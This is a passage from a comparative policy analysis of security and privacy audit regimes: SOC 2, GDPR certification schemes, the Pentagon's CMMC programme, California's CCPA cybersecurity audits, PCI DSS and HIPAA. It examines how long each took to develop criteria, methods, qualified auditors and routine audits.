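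SOC 2 did get some help from the law. Section 404 got thousands of listed companies into the habit of asking suppliers for an accountant's report, and the work it created taught many accountants how to write one. A security standard launched in 2011 without those customers and auditors would probably have spread more slowly. WebTrust and SysTrust, which had similar criteria and the accountants' backing, were never widely adopted.

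But customers can only require proof from companies that need their business. A software start-up that sells to banks has to produce a report, while the maker of a phone app with a million individual users may never be asked for one. Customers also don't necessarily care about the quality of the report. If a purchasing department just needs a SOC 2 report on file, it can accept a cheap one, and the supplier has little reason to pay for anything better. Some buyers do read the reports and reject ones that look copied.

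SOC 2 had criteria, a method and licensed auditors in 2011, and its audits probably became routine within a few years. By 2017, peer review was in place and the criteria had been revised, so SOC 2 could count as mature by the seven milestones six years after it began. But in 2026 the AICPA was still explaining to peer reviewers how to spot a copied report.

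## GDPR: certification written into law and slow to arrive

The GDPR, adopted in 2016, provided for privacy certification, but the first certificate under a Europe-wide scheme came in June 2024. For years, European certification had few criteria, auditors or paying customers, all of which SOC 2 had without a law behind it.

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU, from airlines to village sports clubs. Organisations must comply and be able to show that they do, for instance by keeping a record of what data they hold and why. They don't have to hire an outside auditor, whereas companies that settle privacy cases with the US Federal Trade Commission often must. Articles 42 and 43 offer certification as a voluntary way to show compliance.

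### From a draft scheme to a certificate

A scheme's owner, which may be a company, an association or a regulator, writes the criteria and submits them to a national data protection authority. That authority reviews them and sends them to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities. If the scheme is for one country, the EDPB gives an opinion and the national authority then decides. If it is for the whole EU, the EDPB approves the criteria, and the scheme becomes a European Data Protection Seal.

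After the criteria are approved, a certification body still needs accreditation before it can audit applicants and issue certificates, which last up to three years. Each country can leave accreditation to its data protection authority, its general accreditation body or both. Greece uses its accreditation body, according to the Hellenic DPA's *Certification*. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, accredits certification bodies itself.

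Luxembourg took two schemes through this chain. The CNPD wrote GDPR-CARPA, a national scheme. The European Centre for Certification and Privacy, also in Luxembourg, owns Europrivacy, which came out of an EU research programme.

| Date | Scheme | Step | Years since GDPR applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | CARPA | First public consultation | 0.1 |
| November 2018 | Europrivacy | Already on offer to companies | 0.5 |
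| May 2021 | CARPA | Second consultation | 3.0 |
| February 2022 | CARPA | Board gives its opinion | 3.7 |
| May 2022 | CARPA | CNPD adopts the criteria | 4.0 |
| 10 October 2022 | Europrivacy | Board approves the first European seal | 4.4 |
| 12 October 2022 | CARPA | CNPD accredits the first certification body | 4.4 |
| March 2024 | Europrivacy | European accreditation bodies accept the scheme | 5.8 |
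| June 2024 | Europrivacy | First certificate | 6.1 |
| October 2025 | Europrivacy | CNPD accredits a first certifier in the scheme's home country | 7.4 |

The formal steps were often quick. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2022 on the Europrivacy criteria of certification* (2022) records that Luxembourg submitted the criteria on 28 September 2022, so the Board approved them in twelve days. Yet almost four years earlier, EuropaWire (2018) had carried an announcement in which an American company, Anonos, praised the Europrivacy certification it had already used. Most of the work happened before formal submission. National authorities review a draft informally, sometimes for more than a year, and submit it when they expect it to pass.

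The reviewers were also still working out their methods. The Board's guidance on assessing certification criteria was out for public consultation until May 2021, three years after GDPR began to apply. According to CNPD's *Rapport annuel 2025*, a European drafting team was still developing a common review method in 2025.

Another 17 months passed between the Board's approval of Europrivacy and its acceptance for accreditation. The Board had approved only the criteria, not the evaluation methods, and had noticed that the two did not always match. For example, one criterion required a way to detect intrusions, but the suggested check was a penetration test, which shows whether someone can break in, not whether anyone would notice. The Board warned that such inconsistencies might delay accreditation, but it is unclear whether they did.

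Ziegler, who chairs Europrivacy's board of experts, dates the acceptance to 6 March in *Reducing risks and valuing compliance with the European Data Protection Seal*. PwC Luxembourg's *A Europe First* (2024) announced the first seal that June.

Luxembourg itself was slower. *Délibération 14/2024 du 23 février 2024* (CNPD, 2024) approved the accreditation requirements for schemes other than the CNPD's own, so until then no certifier could qualify there for Europrivacy. EY had been accredited for CARPA since 2022, but each scheme needs a separate approval, and EY got its second three years after its first. The CNPD aims to decide an application within six months, so the procedure accounts for only part of the three-year gap. Firms may have seen too little business to hurry. The CNPD added another certifier, HACA Partners, in February 2026 (CNPD, 2026).

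### An audit much like SOC 2

CNPD's *The certification scheme "GDPR CARPA"* describes an audit under ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard accountants use, with a Type 2 report. If a bank promises to answer customers' requests for their data within a month, the auditor picks requests from the log and compares the dates, as a SOC 2 auditor would. The certificate lasts three years, but the bank has to pass a full audit every year.

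The scheme does not cover services aimed at children under 16, data on criminal convictions, or processing that two organisations control jointly. Applicants must have a data protection officer even if the law does not require one. On security, the auditor checks only whether the organisation has a system for choosing measures, and the CNPD advises anyone who wants assurance about the measures themselves to look at other certifications.

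CARPA is open only to organisations in Luxembourg. CNPD's *Certification in the field of data protection* (2022) announced EY's accreditation as the first in Europe. Grant Thornton was accredited in May 2023, and three firms held accreditation by February 2026.

### Thirty-one entries

Europrivacy certificates are easier to count than SOC 2 reports because each one becomes valid only once it appears in the scheme's public registry. Europrivacy listed 31 certificates in November 2026, up from 24 in May.

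There are fewer organisations than entries, because Iberdrola, the Spanish energy company, and Leapmotor, a Chinese carmaker, account for three entries each, and Vinted, Huawei and the analytics firm Piano for two each. Certificates under CARPA and other national schemes would add to the total. Even so, ISO's survey counted 7,732 ISO 27001 certificates in 2007, two years after that standard became international. ISO 27001 had a head start from its British predecessor, but regulators in 30 countries recognised Europrivacy.

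There are more schemes than this demand seems to justify. CNIL's *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), a map by the French data protection authority, shows a dozen in force in January 2026, although some of the French ones certify the skills of data protection officers or the quality of training courses. The EDPB's register, *Certification Mechanisms and Data Protection Seals and Marks*, has 17 entries, including seals from the Dutch firm Brand Compliance and the German firm EuroPriSe.

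Of the seven milestones, GDPR certification has reached approved criteria, an audit method and accredited certifiers. In Luxembourg the certifiers also undergo an annual surveillance audit, which began before they had done much certification work. Routine audits are missing, so more than eight years after the duty to show compliance became binding, there is no working audit practice.

### Codes of conduct and the British schemes

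Codes of conduct, another voluntary tool under GDPR, arrived sooner than certification. A trade association writes rules for its sector, a regulator approves them, and a monitoring body checks the companies that sign up. The *Public Register* of CISPE, an association of cloud providers, dates the French approval of the association's code to 2021. Belgium's regulator approved another cloud code the same year. By January 2026, CNIL listed codes in other fields, including credit, advertising and insurance.

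Codes are narrower than a general certification scheme, which probably made them easier to approve. A cloud provider mostly stores data on its customers' instructions, so a code can leave out many of the customer's duties. Codes can also accept weaker proof of compliance. Under the CISPE code, a provider can assess itself and appear in the register for up to a year as a "Candidate to the Code", though the code also offers an audited route. But codes had problems too. In *Echoes of Synergy*, SCOPE Europe, which monitors the Belgian-approved code, calls for clearer and more uniform procedures.

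Britain kept GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and the Information Commissioner took over the Board's role of keeping the register. With no Board to consult, the Commissioner approved the first British certification criteria in August 2021, fourteen months before Europrivacy was approved. The British criteria covered narrow subjects, such as the disposal of old computer equipment and age checks, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference in timing came from having a single regulator.

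France has since shown that a general scheme can also be approved quickly. The law firm Lexing filed its criteria in January 2025, the Board gave its opinion in April, and the regulator approved the scheme on 10 July (CNIL's *Deliberation 2025 064 du 10 juillet 2025* (2025)). Approval took under six months from filing, though there may have been informal talks before that. Later schemes can also copy from earlier opinions.

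### Why it took so long

Much of GDPR is hard to turn into a test. A PCI assessor can look at a database and see whether the card numbers are encrypted. Europrivacy's criteria require a check that each use of data has a lawful basis. One such basis is the organisation's "legitimate interests", which have to be weighed against the rights of the people concerned. Amazon relied on legitimate interests for advertising based on people's online behaviour, but the CNPD rejected that in 2021, and an appeal court agreed in March 2026 (CNPD (2026)). An auditor asked to certify this advertising in 2020 would have had to guess whether Amazon's legal basis was valid.

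GDPR certification also applies only to specific data-processing operations. Europrivacy explains that Article 42 does not allow certification of a whole company, or even of its management system. Vinted, a marketplace for second-hand clothes, has one certificate for handling users' requests about their data and another for the moderation that detects breaches of its terms. Neither covers its advertising. A company that uses personal data in fifty ways would need to define and document each one and pay for its audit, and would still have no single certificate to show a customer.

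Ziegler considers this an advantage because a company can start with the data that matters most. He also argues that a certificate with a precise scope deserves more trust than a general one. He has a point, since an ISO 27001 certificate can sound comprehensive while covering very little. But a purchasing department that wants one answer about a supplier will probably still ask for ISO 27001.

Many national authorities have to agree, and national laws differ in matters such as employee records. The Board expects the criteria for a European seal to take these differences into account. Europrivacy does this by requiring each applicant to write a report on the national rules that apply to it. The scheme's owner supplies a list of requirements for each country, but applicants may not treat the list as complete, so some of the legal work has to be repeated for every certificate. EU cybersecurity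 certification has also been slow. Tar and Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU review of cyber rules shows slow certification process, seven countries say*, report that seven governments complained that the EU's Cybersecurity Act had produced only one certification framework in six years.

The authorities were also short of staff. Only five data protection authorities said they had enough, according to the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024). Reviewing a voluntary scheme takes staff time away from complaints, which authorities have a legal duty to handle.

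Companies had little reason to push for certification. The Board's opinion on Europrivacy repeats the rule that a certificate does not reduce an organisation's responsibility or limit what regulators can do to it. Europrivacy's *1st European Data Protection Seal* does list certification as a mitigating factor when a regulator sets a fine, and a company choosing a supplier to handle its data can point to the supplier's certificate as evidence of care. These benefits matter most to a company that expects trouble with regulators. Visa, by contrast, gave compliant merchants a lower fee on every transaction.

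Weak demand and slow approval reinforce each other, so it is hard to tell how much each one delayed certification. Slow approval explains why there were no certificates before 2022. It explains less of the low uptake after June 2024, when companies could buy a certificate but few did.

### Whether the delay protected quality

The Commission reported in 2024 that certification was little used because the process was slow and complex. It asked the Board and the national authorities to engage with scheme owners during approval, explain the tools to likely users and give "clear timelines for approvals". It did not propose to make certification compulsory or to remove any steps from the process.

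Defenders of the process can answer that a weak European seal would mislead people in 30 countries at once. Ziegler concedes that it took time to get so many countries to adopt a common mechanism, and says the criteria focus on factual evidence so that auditors will interpret them the same way. The CNPD revised CARPA after comments from companies and other regulators. The dispute over Delve shows the opposite risk, in a market where no regulator approves the auditors for each scheme.

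This is a fair defence of the time spent on criteria, but a weaker one of the later delays. Waiting until February 2024 to adopt Luxembourg's accreditation requirements did not improve Europrivacy's criteria, and the CNPD could have prepared those requirements while the Board was reviewing the scheme. So far, too few certificates have been issued to check whether the careful process produced better audits.

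In April 2026 the Board opened Europrivacy to companies outside Europe that have to follow GDPR, and approved a version that companies can use as a legal basis for sending data abroad (IAPP's *GDPR certification goes global* (2026)). The transfer version may create more demand than the original seal did, because exporters already need a legal basis for each transfer and the certificate would provide one.

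### Investigations and fines in the meantime

Regulators enforced the law without waiting for certification. By the Commission's 2024 report, the German authorities had opened 7,647 investigations on their own initiative, Hungary's 3,332, Austria's 1,681 and France's 1,571. Germany had imposed 2,106 fines, Spain 1,596 and Liechtenstein three. PPC Land's *GDPR report* (2024) puts total EU fines at €4.2 billion. Authorities imposed another €1.15 billion in 2025, according to MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025*. Nearly half of that came from one €530 million Irish fine against a social media company over data transfers.

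Unlike an audit, an investigation usually starts with a complaint or a suspicion, so a company that hears nothing from its regulator doesn't learn whether it complies. In Luxembourg, for example, CNPD's *Annual report 2025* (2026) lists 846 new complaints and 59 investigation cases. The regulator closed 613 national complaints that year, and 226 of them led to corrective measures or a request to comply. It issued seven fines totalling €216,061, averaging about €31,000 each.

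The CNPD also fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over its advertising practices, one of the largest GDPR fines. The appeal court annulled the fine in March 2026 because later EU case law requires a regulator to examine whether a company was at fault, for example through negligence, before fining it (Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026)). The CNPD has to reassess the penalty, but Amazon had already changed its advertising practices to comply with the CNPD's order by the time of the hearing.

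## US defence contractors and California businesses: audits phased in by date

Two American mandates made audits compulsory and announced the dates well ahead so that companies and auditors could prepare, whereas the EU left GDPR certification voluntary and set no date for it. The Pentagon was due to bring in outside assessors for its contractors on 10 November 2026, but it suspended that step four months beforehand. California's first audit reports are due in April 2028.

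### Contractors who graded themselves

Companies that work for the US military often hold files that are sensitive but not secret, such as a machine shop's drawings for a landing-gear part. The government calls these files controlled unclassified information. A standard clause in defence contracts requires companies that hold them to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements from the US standards agency, and to require the same of their subcontractors. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to comply.

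For years the Pentagon mostly relied on defence contractors to report their own compliance with its cybersecurity requirements. According to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that set up the current scheme, a company bidding for a contract simply stated that it met the requirements. From November 2020 it also had to score itself out of 110 and file the score in a government database. A company that fell short had to write a plan for closing the gaps, but NIST SP 800-171 set no deadline for carrying it out. The Pentagon's own assessors checked some contractors, including the largest, but had assessed only 357 organisations by October 2024.

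In 2019 the Pentagon announced that it would move away from "self-attestation" and develop CMMC. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) says the later move to outside verification came from doubts about whether contractors had the required controls. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits CMMC's assessors, told the Pentagon that contractors had not met their obligations and had misreported their compliance, even though they could be sued under the False Claims Act.

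The Cyber AB's opinion of self-assessment needs some discounting, because the organization would have little to do if self-assessment worked. Its own experience is more useful. It had to meet the same 110 requirements, and it admits that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor" of the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It also says IT staff have an incentive not to report gaps, because managers may see those gaps as the staff's failure.

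In August 2026, Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that contractors had similar doubts about their own scores, just as those scores reached a record high. Higher scores could mean better security or more generous marking. This evidence doesn't show how many contractors overstated their compliance or by how much, and the Pentagon had no good way of finding out.

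### From the first model to the first phase

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Pentagon announces that it will develop CMMC |
| Early 2020 | First model |
| November 2020 | Interim rule takes effect, with a five-year phase-in |
| March 2021 | Pentagon starts an internal review after about 750 public comments |
| November 2021 | Simplified model |
| December 2023 | Proposed programme rule |
| October 2024 | Final programme rule, in force from 16 December |
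| 10 November 2025 | Contract rule takes effect and Phase 1 begins |
| 13 July 2026 | Pentagon suspends Phase 2 |
| 10 November 2026 | Original start of Phase 2 |

Under the first plan, CMMC would have been fully in place by late 2025. Instead, Phase 1 of its replacement began in November 2025 and required only self-assessments.

The simplified model has three levels instead of five. Level 1 covers routine contract information and has 15 basic requirements, which companies check themselves every year. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information and uses the 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171. An outside firm assesses most Level 2 companies every three years, and a company executive affirms compliance each year in between. Level 3 adds 24 requirements for the most sensitive work and is assessed by the government.

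The new model also limited the open-ended plans. A company can pass Level 2 provisionally with a score of at least 80% if its gaps are of a permitted kind. It then has 180 days to close them and pass a second check.

Most of the delay came from redesigning the levels and passing two sets of federal regulations, one to create the programme and one to put it into contracts. The Cyber AB describes a "protracted three-year federal rulemaking pause" during which the assessors it had recruited had to wait. Writing criteria and a method added very little to the delay, because NIST SP 800-171 was already in the contracts and a companion document broke its 110 requirements into 320 objectives that an assessor could test.

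The Pentagon phased in the requirements by type of assessment to give assessors time to train and companies time to learn what they had to do. Associated Builders and Contractors (2024), a construction trade association, passed on industry feedback about the proposed rule, which mainly concerned unclear definitions, cost and the capacity to do the assessments. The final rule lengthened Phase 1 from six months to a year, according to Crowell & Moring's *Cybersecurity Matured*. This gave assessors more time but did not lower costs.

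### How many assessors it would take

By August 2026 the programme had just over 110 authorised assessment firms and 1,100 certified assessors. They had issued about 2,000 Level 2 certificates since early 2025, roughly 1,300 a year.

The number of companies that need a certificate is less certain. The 2024 rule estimates 8,350 medium and large ones, but small firms are the majority. *The Self-Assessment Grace Period Is Ending*, by the compliance hosting company GovDataHosting, puts the number of firms needing Level 2 at about 80,000. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025) reports that the Pentagon expected 35% of its suppliers to need an outside Level 2 assessment and 2% to be able to assess themselves at that level. If the 80,000 firms split in the same proportion, about 76,000 would need an outside assessor.

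| | Medium and large firms | All firms |
|---|---|---|
| Need an outside assessment | 8,350 | About 76,000 |
| Assessments a year, if each firm has one every three years | About 2,800 | About 25,000 |
| Time to assess every firm once at 1,300 a year | Over 6 years | Nearly 60 years |
| Assessments a year for each three-person team | 8 | 69 |

The last row reflects a rule that every Level 2 assessment needs at least three certified assessors. The 1,100 assessors can form 366 teams, and each team would have to finish an assessment about every four working days, all year, to cover every firm.

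The number of extra assessors the programme needs depends on how long an assessment takes. If a team could finish one in two weeks, including preparation and the report, it could do about 25 a year. Covering all 76,000 firms would then take about 3,000 assessors, nearly three times the current number. If an assessment took a month, the programme would need more than 6,000. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who want thousands of assessment firms instead of about 100. With 2,000 firms, each would do about one assessment a month.

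The Pentagon didn't need all of this capacity in November 2026, because the requirement would have applied only to new contracts and reached full coverage in late 2028. Its 2024 forecast was 135 outside assessments in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. The total is 7,512, so the forecast probably covers only the 8,350 medium and large firms. Assessors had already issued more than twice as many certificates as the first two years required, although some went to small firms.

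Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, nevertheless gave the shortage as one reason for the suspension, saying there were too few assessors to do all the evaluations needed by the November deadline (Lopez's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026)). Whether she was right depends on how many small firms would have needed a certificate in the first year, which the Pentagon could have influenced by choosing which contracts to include. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. That seems optimistic for 76,000 firms but quite plausible for the medium and large ones.

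Some of the assessor shortage came from the programme's rules. Every assessor has to pass a government background investigation, which takes several months. The Cyber AB suggests replacing it with a commercial check, since contractors' staff handle the same files without a government investigation. It also suggests cutting the minimum team from three assessors to two, so the same assessors could form 550 teams instead of 366.

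Uncertainty about the dates probably made the shortage of assessors worse. Training as an assessor pays off only if contractors have to buy assessments, so each postponement discourages people from training. The Pentagon then has fewer assessors at the next deadline and more reason to postpone again. The Cyber AB warned that its assessors could not survive another long pause while the Pentagon rewrites the rules.

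### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended Phase 2 and set up a task force to review the whole programme. Phase 1 and the security clause stayed in force. For now the department is relying on self-assessments and a limited number of government assessments, much as it did before 2019, but a contractor may now need a current self-assessment and a yearly affirmation to win a contract.

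Cost was the main objection. The US Small Business Administration estimated that outside certification could cost a small firm as much as $593,800, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). Davies said CMMC hit small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard" and drove some away from defence work.

Most of that sum can't be the assessors' fee. Even at $300 an hour, it would pay three assessors for about 660 hours each, or roughly four months of full-time work assessing one small firm. The rest presumably goes on software, consultants and staff time to meet the 110 requirements, which the contract clause had already imposed. The Cyber AB makes this argument, and points out that about 80% of assessment firms are small businesses that had to meet the same requirements. A company that had already complied would newly have to pay for the assessment and the preparation for it. A company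 that had told the Pentagon it complied when it didn't would face the whole bill.

That is a good reply to the claim that certification created the cost, but it does not help a machine shop that can't afford to meet the 110 requirements. The Pentagon may prefer a supplier with weaker security to no supplier. If so, it could openly lower the requirements for that kind of work, or give small firms access to a secure system run by the government or a larger contractor, an option the Cyber AB also suggests.

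The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, with over 10,000 pages of documents (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Davies said more than half of the respondents supported the pause. This is a fairly modest majority, given that many of them stood to save money, although assessors also responded. The assessors asked how the Pentagon would now prove that contractors were following the rules, and Davies agreed that it still had to work this out.

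She also objected that an assessment shows a company's security at only one moment, and that CMMC protects data but not the machines on a production line. Contractors complained that government offices mark sensitive files inconsistently, which leaves contractors unsure which of their systems the requirements cover. Universities, which do defence research, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, 2026). In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former Pentagon chief information officer, opposed any loosening of the standard.

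The task force's 60 days ended on 11 September, and officials were still reading the responses two days before that. In late October the task force outlined short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's problems (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)), but outside assessments did not become compulsory on 10 November.

Many contractors are still pursuing certification despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports on a Redspin survey in which most respondents either had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards one, and their security spending had hardly changed. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, and its survey respondents may be keener on certification than most contractors. But the result makes sense, because a company that has already done most of the work has little to gain by stopping.

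### California: five years to write the rule

In November 2020 Californians approved the California Privacy Rights Act, a ballot measure that strengthened the state's privacy law. The measure also directed a new regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, to write rules, including some on cybersecurity audits.

The agency started work in 2021 but did not open the formal process until November 2024. Its board approved the rules 5–0 in July 2025. The state's Office of Administrative Law cleared them on 23 September, and they took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026). A little under five years passed between the ballot vote and the final rule, about as long as the Pentagon took to go from its first model to its programme rule.

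California's audits, which start with the largest businesses, apply to companies that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also apply to companies with revenue above about $26.6 million that handle the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households, or sensitive information on at least 50,000 consumers. Wyrick Robbins' *California's New CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Regulations* attributes these thresholds to the agency's view that such businesses pose the greatest risk.

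| Annual revenue | Year the first audit covers | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million | 2027 | 1 April 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 2028 | 1 April 2029 |
| Under $50 million | 2029 | 1 April 2030 |

After April 2030, any business that meets the criteria in a given year will need an audit for that year. A gym chain with revenue of $60 million and 260,000 Californian members would produce its first report in 2029. The largest businesses have little lead time left, because their first audits cover the year beginning 1 January 2027.

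### Who may audit, and what they may reuse

The auditor has to be a "qualified, objective, independent professional" with expertise in both cybersecurity and auditing, but can be an employee. According to *Updated CPPA Rules Raise the Bar for Current Cybersecurity Audits* in Today's General Counsel, the main limit is that auditors may not be directly involved in the systems they evaluate. The gym chain's internal audit department could therefore do the work if it did not also run the company's network. No outside body has to approve the auditor beforehand.

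The audit requirements are stricter. The auditor must examine 18 areas of security and rely on evidence, not just on what managers say. The report must describe any weaknesses in detail and include a plan and timetable for fixing them.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *California Adopts Regulations on Cybersecurity Audits* explains that an executive of the business must certify to the state privacy agency each year that the audit is complete, but the business does not have to submit the report. The agency might therefore see a bad audit only after something else has gone wrong, whereas a customer who asks for a SOC 2 report gets to read it.

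Ropes & Gray expects the reports to become key documents in investigations and lawsuits after cyberattacks. It advises businesses to run a mock audit under a lawyer's guidance, leaving time to fix problems before the first formal report. A business that follows this advice will probably improve its security, but it will also have a strong reason to keep embarrassing findings out of the official report, which could make the reports less useful to the regulator.

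A business can use an audit that it prepared for another purpose if the audit meets California's requirements, either on its own or with additional work. Faegre Drinker's *Cybersecurity Audits Under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA)* gives the example of an audit using NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general guide to managing security risks. Reuse depends on what the audit covered, so a company with a SOC 2 report might be able to use much of it, but only for the systems and months that the report covers. A company with an ISO 27001 certificate for one data centre would have a lot to add.

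CMMC gives contractors less credit for checks made under other schemes. The Cyber AB wants the Pentagon to credit requirements that accredited auditors have already checked under those schemes, so that contractors do not have to pay for the same test twice.

Businesses had less success in changing California's rule than contractors had with CMMC. In the last comment period, 70 stakeholders sent the agency 575 pages of comments, and it left the text unchanged (Mondaq's *CPPA Approves Cybersecurity, Automated Decisionmaking, and Risk Assessment Regulations*). The agency gave its reasons in a formal statement and agreed to prepare a guide explaining why it had not adopted the suggestions. The rule already limits the burden by allowing internal auditors, reuse of existing audits and later deadlines for smaller businesses.

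### What each used the time for

| Milestone | CMMC, Level 2 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Audit duty adopted | November 2020, revised 2024–2025 | November 2020 |
| Audit duty binding | Self-assessment from November 2025; outside assessment suspended | 2027 for the largest businesses |
| Criteria published | Already existed | September 2025 |
| Audit method published | Already existed | No common procedure |
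| Auditors qualified | Over 110 firms by August 2026 | No accreditation |
| Audits routine | Not yet | First reports due 2028 |

The Pentagon used part of the long lead time to build a supply of auditors. It hired an accreditation body, and government assessors checked the security of assessment firms before those firms could assess anyone else. Some applicants failed. California used its time to write criteria and then to let businesses prepare, and it left them to find their own auditors.

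California lets a business use its own staff or an accounting firm that already does its SOC 2 work, which makes a shortage of auditors less likely and the deadlines easier to meet. But two businesses could both certify that they have completed an audit after doing very different amounts of work, and the agency would receive the same form from each. The Pentagon's assessors all work from the same 320 objectives, so their results should be easier to compare, but contractors don't yet have to hire an assessor.

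## How the timelines compare, and whether mandates shortened them

Three of the regimes have timelines of roughly similar length, but the timelines end at different points. Visa had routine audits three years after the common card standard, with 77% of its largest US merchants validated. HHS published its HIPAA audit protocol, a written method, three years and four months after Congress ordered it to audit. The EU approved the criteria for the first European seal almost four and a half years after GDPR applied, and at that point nobody had used them to issue a European certificate.

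The table compares the regimes on the same seven milestones. A dash means the regime has not reached the milestone or has no clear date for it. The last row covers the section 404 audits of listed companies' financial controls, which are not a security regime but are a useful comparison because section 404 is the fastest mandate in this history.

| Regime | Duty adopted | Duty binding | Criteria | Method | Auditors qualified | Audits routine | Auditors inspected |
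|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS, largest US merchants | 2000 | June 2001 | Visa's own by 2001, common standard December 2004 | By mid-2003 | By June 2004 | End of 2007 | November 2008 |
| HIPAA | August 1996 | April 2005 | June 2012 | June 2012 | – | – | – |
| ISO 27001 | None | None | February 1998 | By 1999 | 1999 | About 1999 | 2007 |
| SOC 2 | None | None | 2011 | 2011 | 2011 | Mid-2010s | By 2017 |
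| GDPR certification | April 2016 | May 2018 | May 2022 | October 2022 | October 2022 | – | Luxembourg only |
| CMMC Level 2 | November 2020 | Outside audits suspended | Already existed | Already existed | By early 2025 | – | – |
| California | November 2020 | January 2027 | September 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| Section 404 | July 2002 | November 2004 | Already existed | March 2004 | Already licensed | 2005 | From the start |

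At first a merchant could hire any firm for Visa's audit. Franz (2004), drawing on the experience of a company that had been audited, reported in *Visa's Digital Dozen* that the work took anywhere from a day or two to more than three weeks. Visa responded with a list of approved assessors, which existed by June 2004. In November 2008 the PCI Security Standards Council (2008) began to monitor assessors' performance, with probation or removal as penalties, and planned to phase the programme in through 2009. PCI auditing of the largest merchants therefore took between seven and a half and eight and a half years to mature after the duty became binding.

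### Changing the starting date

The next table shows how many years passed, from each of three starting dates, before auditors had both published criteria and a method. The last column shows the years from the binding duty to a working audit practice. For unfinished cases, it gives the time elapsed by December 2026 as a minimum.

| Regime | From adoption of the duty | From the first provision for audits | From the duty becoming binding | Binding duty to working practice |
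|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 404 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Ready 0.7 early | Under 1 |
| PCI DSS | About 3 | About 3 | About 2 | 6.5 |
| California (criteria only) | 4.9 | 4.9 | Ready 1.3 early | Not yet binding |
| GDPR | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4.4 | At least 8.5 |
| HIPAA | 15.8 | 3.4 | 7.2 | At least 21.6 |

HIPAA's timeline depends the most on the starting date. HIPAA became law on 21 August 1996 and HHS posted the audit protocol on 26 June 2012, 15.8 years later. Counting from the final Security Rule of February 2003 gives 9.3 years, and counting from the audit mandate of 17 February 2009 gives 3.4. By that last count, HHS was faster than California or the EU, and it wrote a whole audit method in less time than California needed for its criteria. A patient whose records were on an unencrypted laptop in 2008 would care more about the 7.2 years between the Security Rule's April 2005 compliance date and the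 protocol, when the rule applied but HHS had not yet published a way to audit it.

California, by contrast, looks slow when measured from the ballot vote but fast when measured from the binding date, because its regulator scheduled the first audit year for after the criteria were finished. Any government can shorten the time from the binding date by postponing the duty, so the binding-date column measures little beyond how long companies were bound without audit criteria.

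The table omits CMMC because its criteria and method existed before the Pentagon decided to require audits. Contractors have had to meet the 110 requirements since the end of 2017, but nearly nine years later, outside assessments are still not routine.

SOC 2's interval also depends on the starting point. It is zero if counted from 2011, when SOC 2 started with everything an auditor needed, but 14 years if counted from 1997, when the accountants launched WebTrust, the earliest predecessor of its criteria.

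### Why some cases were faster

Having usable criteria before a mandate helps. Germany's deadline of two and a half years for grid operators was feasible because ISO 27001 was already in use. The overseer of section 404 audits needed only 19 months to write its standard, partly because companies could use an existing control framework. But criteria alone don't produce audits. Defence contractors had a testable standard for years and mostly assessed themselves against it. HIPAA's criteria have been public for more than 14 years, nearly five times as long as Visa took to go from the common standard to routine audits.

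The first set of criteria also takes longer than later ones. The European Data Protection Board gave its first opinion on a national scheme in February 2022 (EDPB, 2022), 3.7 years after GDPR began to apply. It lists at least three certification opinions between December 2024 and July 2025. Some of the early delay therefore came from learning how to do the work, which the EU will not have to repeat.

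It is less clear how much a single authority helps. Visa wrote the requirements and test procedures, reviewed each completed report and answered with a letter of acceptance. Franz's company missed the letter of several requirements but stayed compliant because its auditors could show Visa that other controls met the purpose. Under GDPR, auditors had no single authority to ask, because regulators in 30 countries had a say. Britain's single regulator approved its first criteria 14 months before the first European seal, though on narrower subjects. But HHS, also a single authority, took six and a half years to finish the Security Rule, and California's agency took almost five to finish its audit rules. A single authority can settle what a requirement means, but it still has to hold consultations, find staff and decide that the work is urgent.

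The certainty of a penalty fits the cases better. Visa's figures allow a rough test, because its 2007 deadlines and monthly fines applied to merchants in Levels 1 and 2 but not to the smaller online merchants in Level 3.

| Visa merchant level | December 2006 | December 2007 | June 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fines from late 2007) | 36% | 77% | 95% |
| 2 (fines from January 2008) | 15% | 62% | 93% |
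| 3 (no fines in this programme) | No figure | 54% | 67% |

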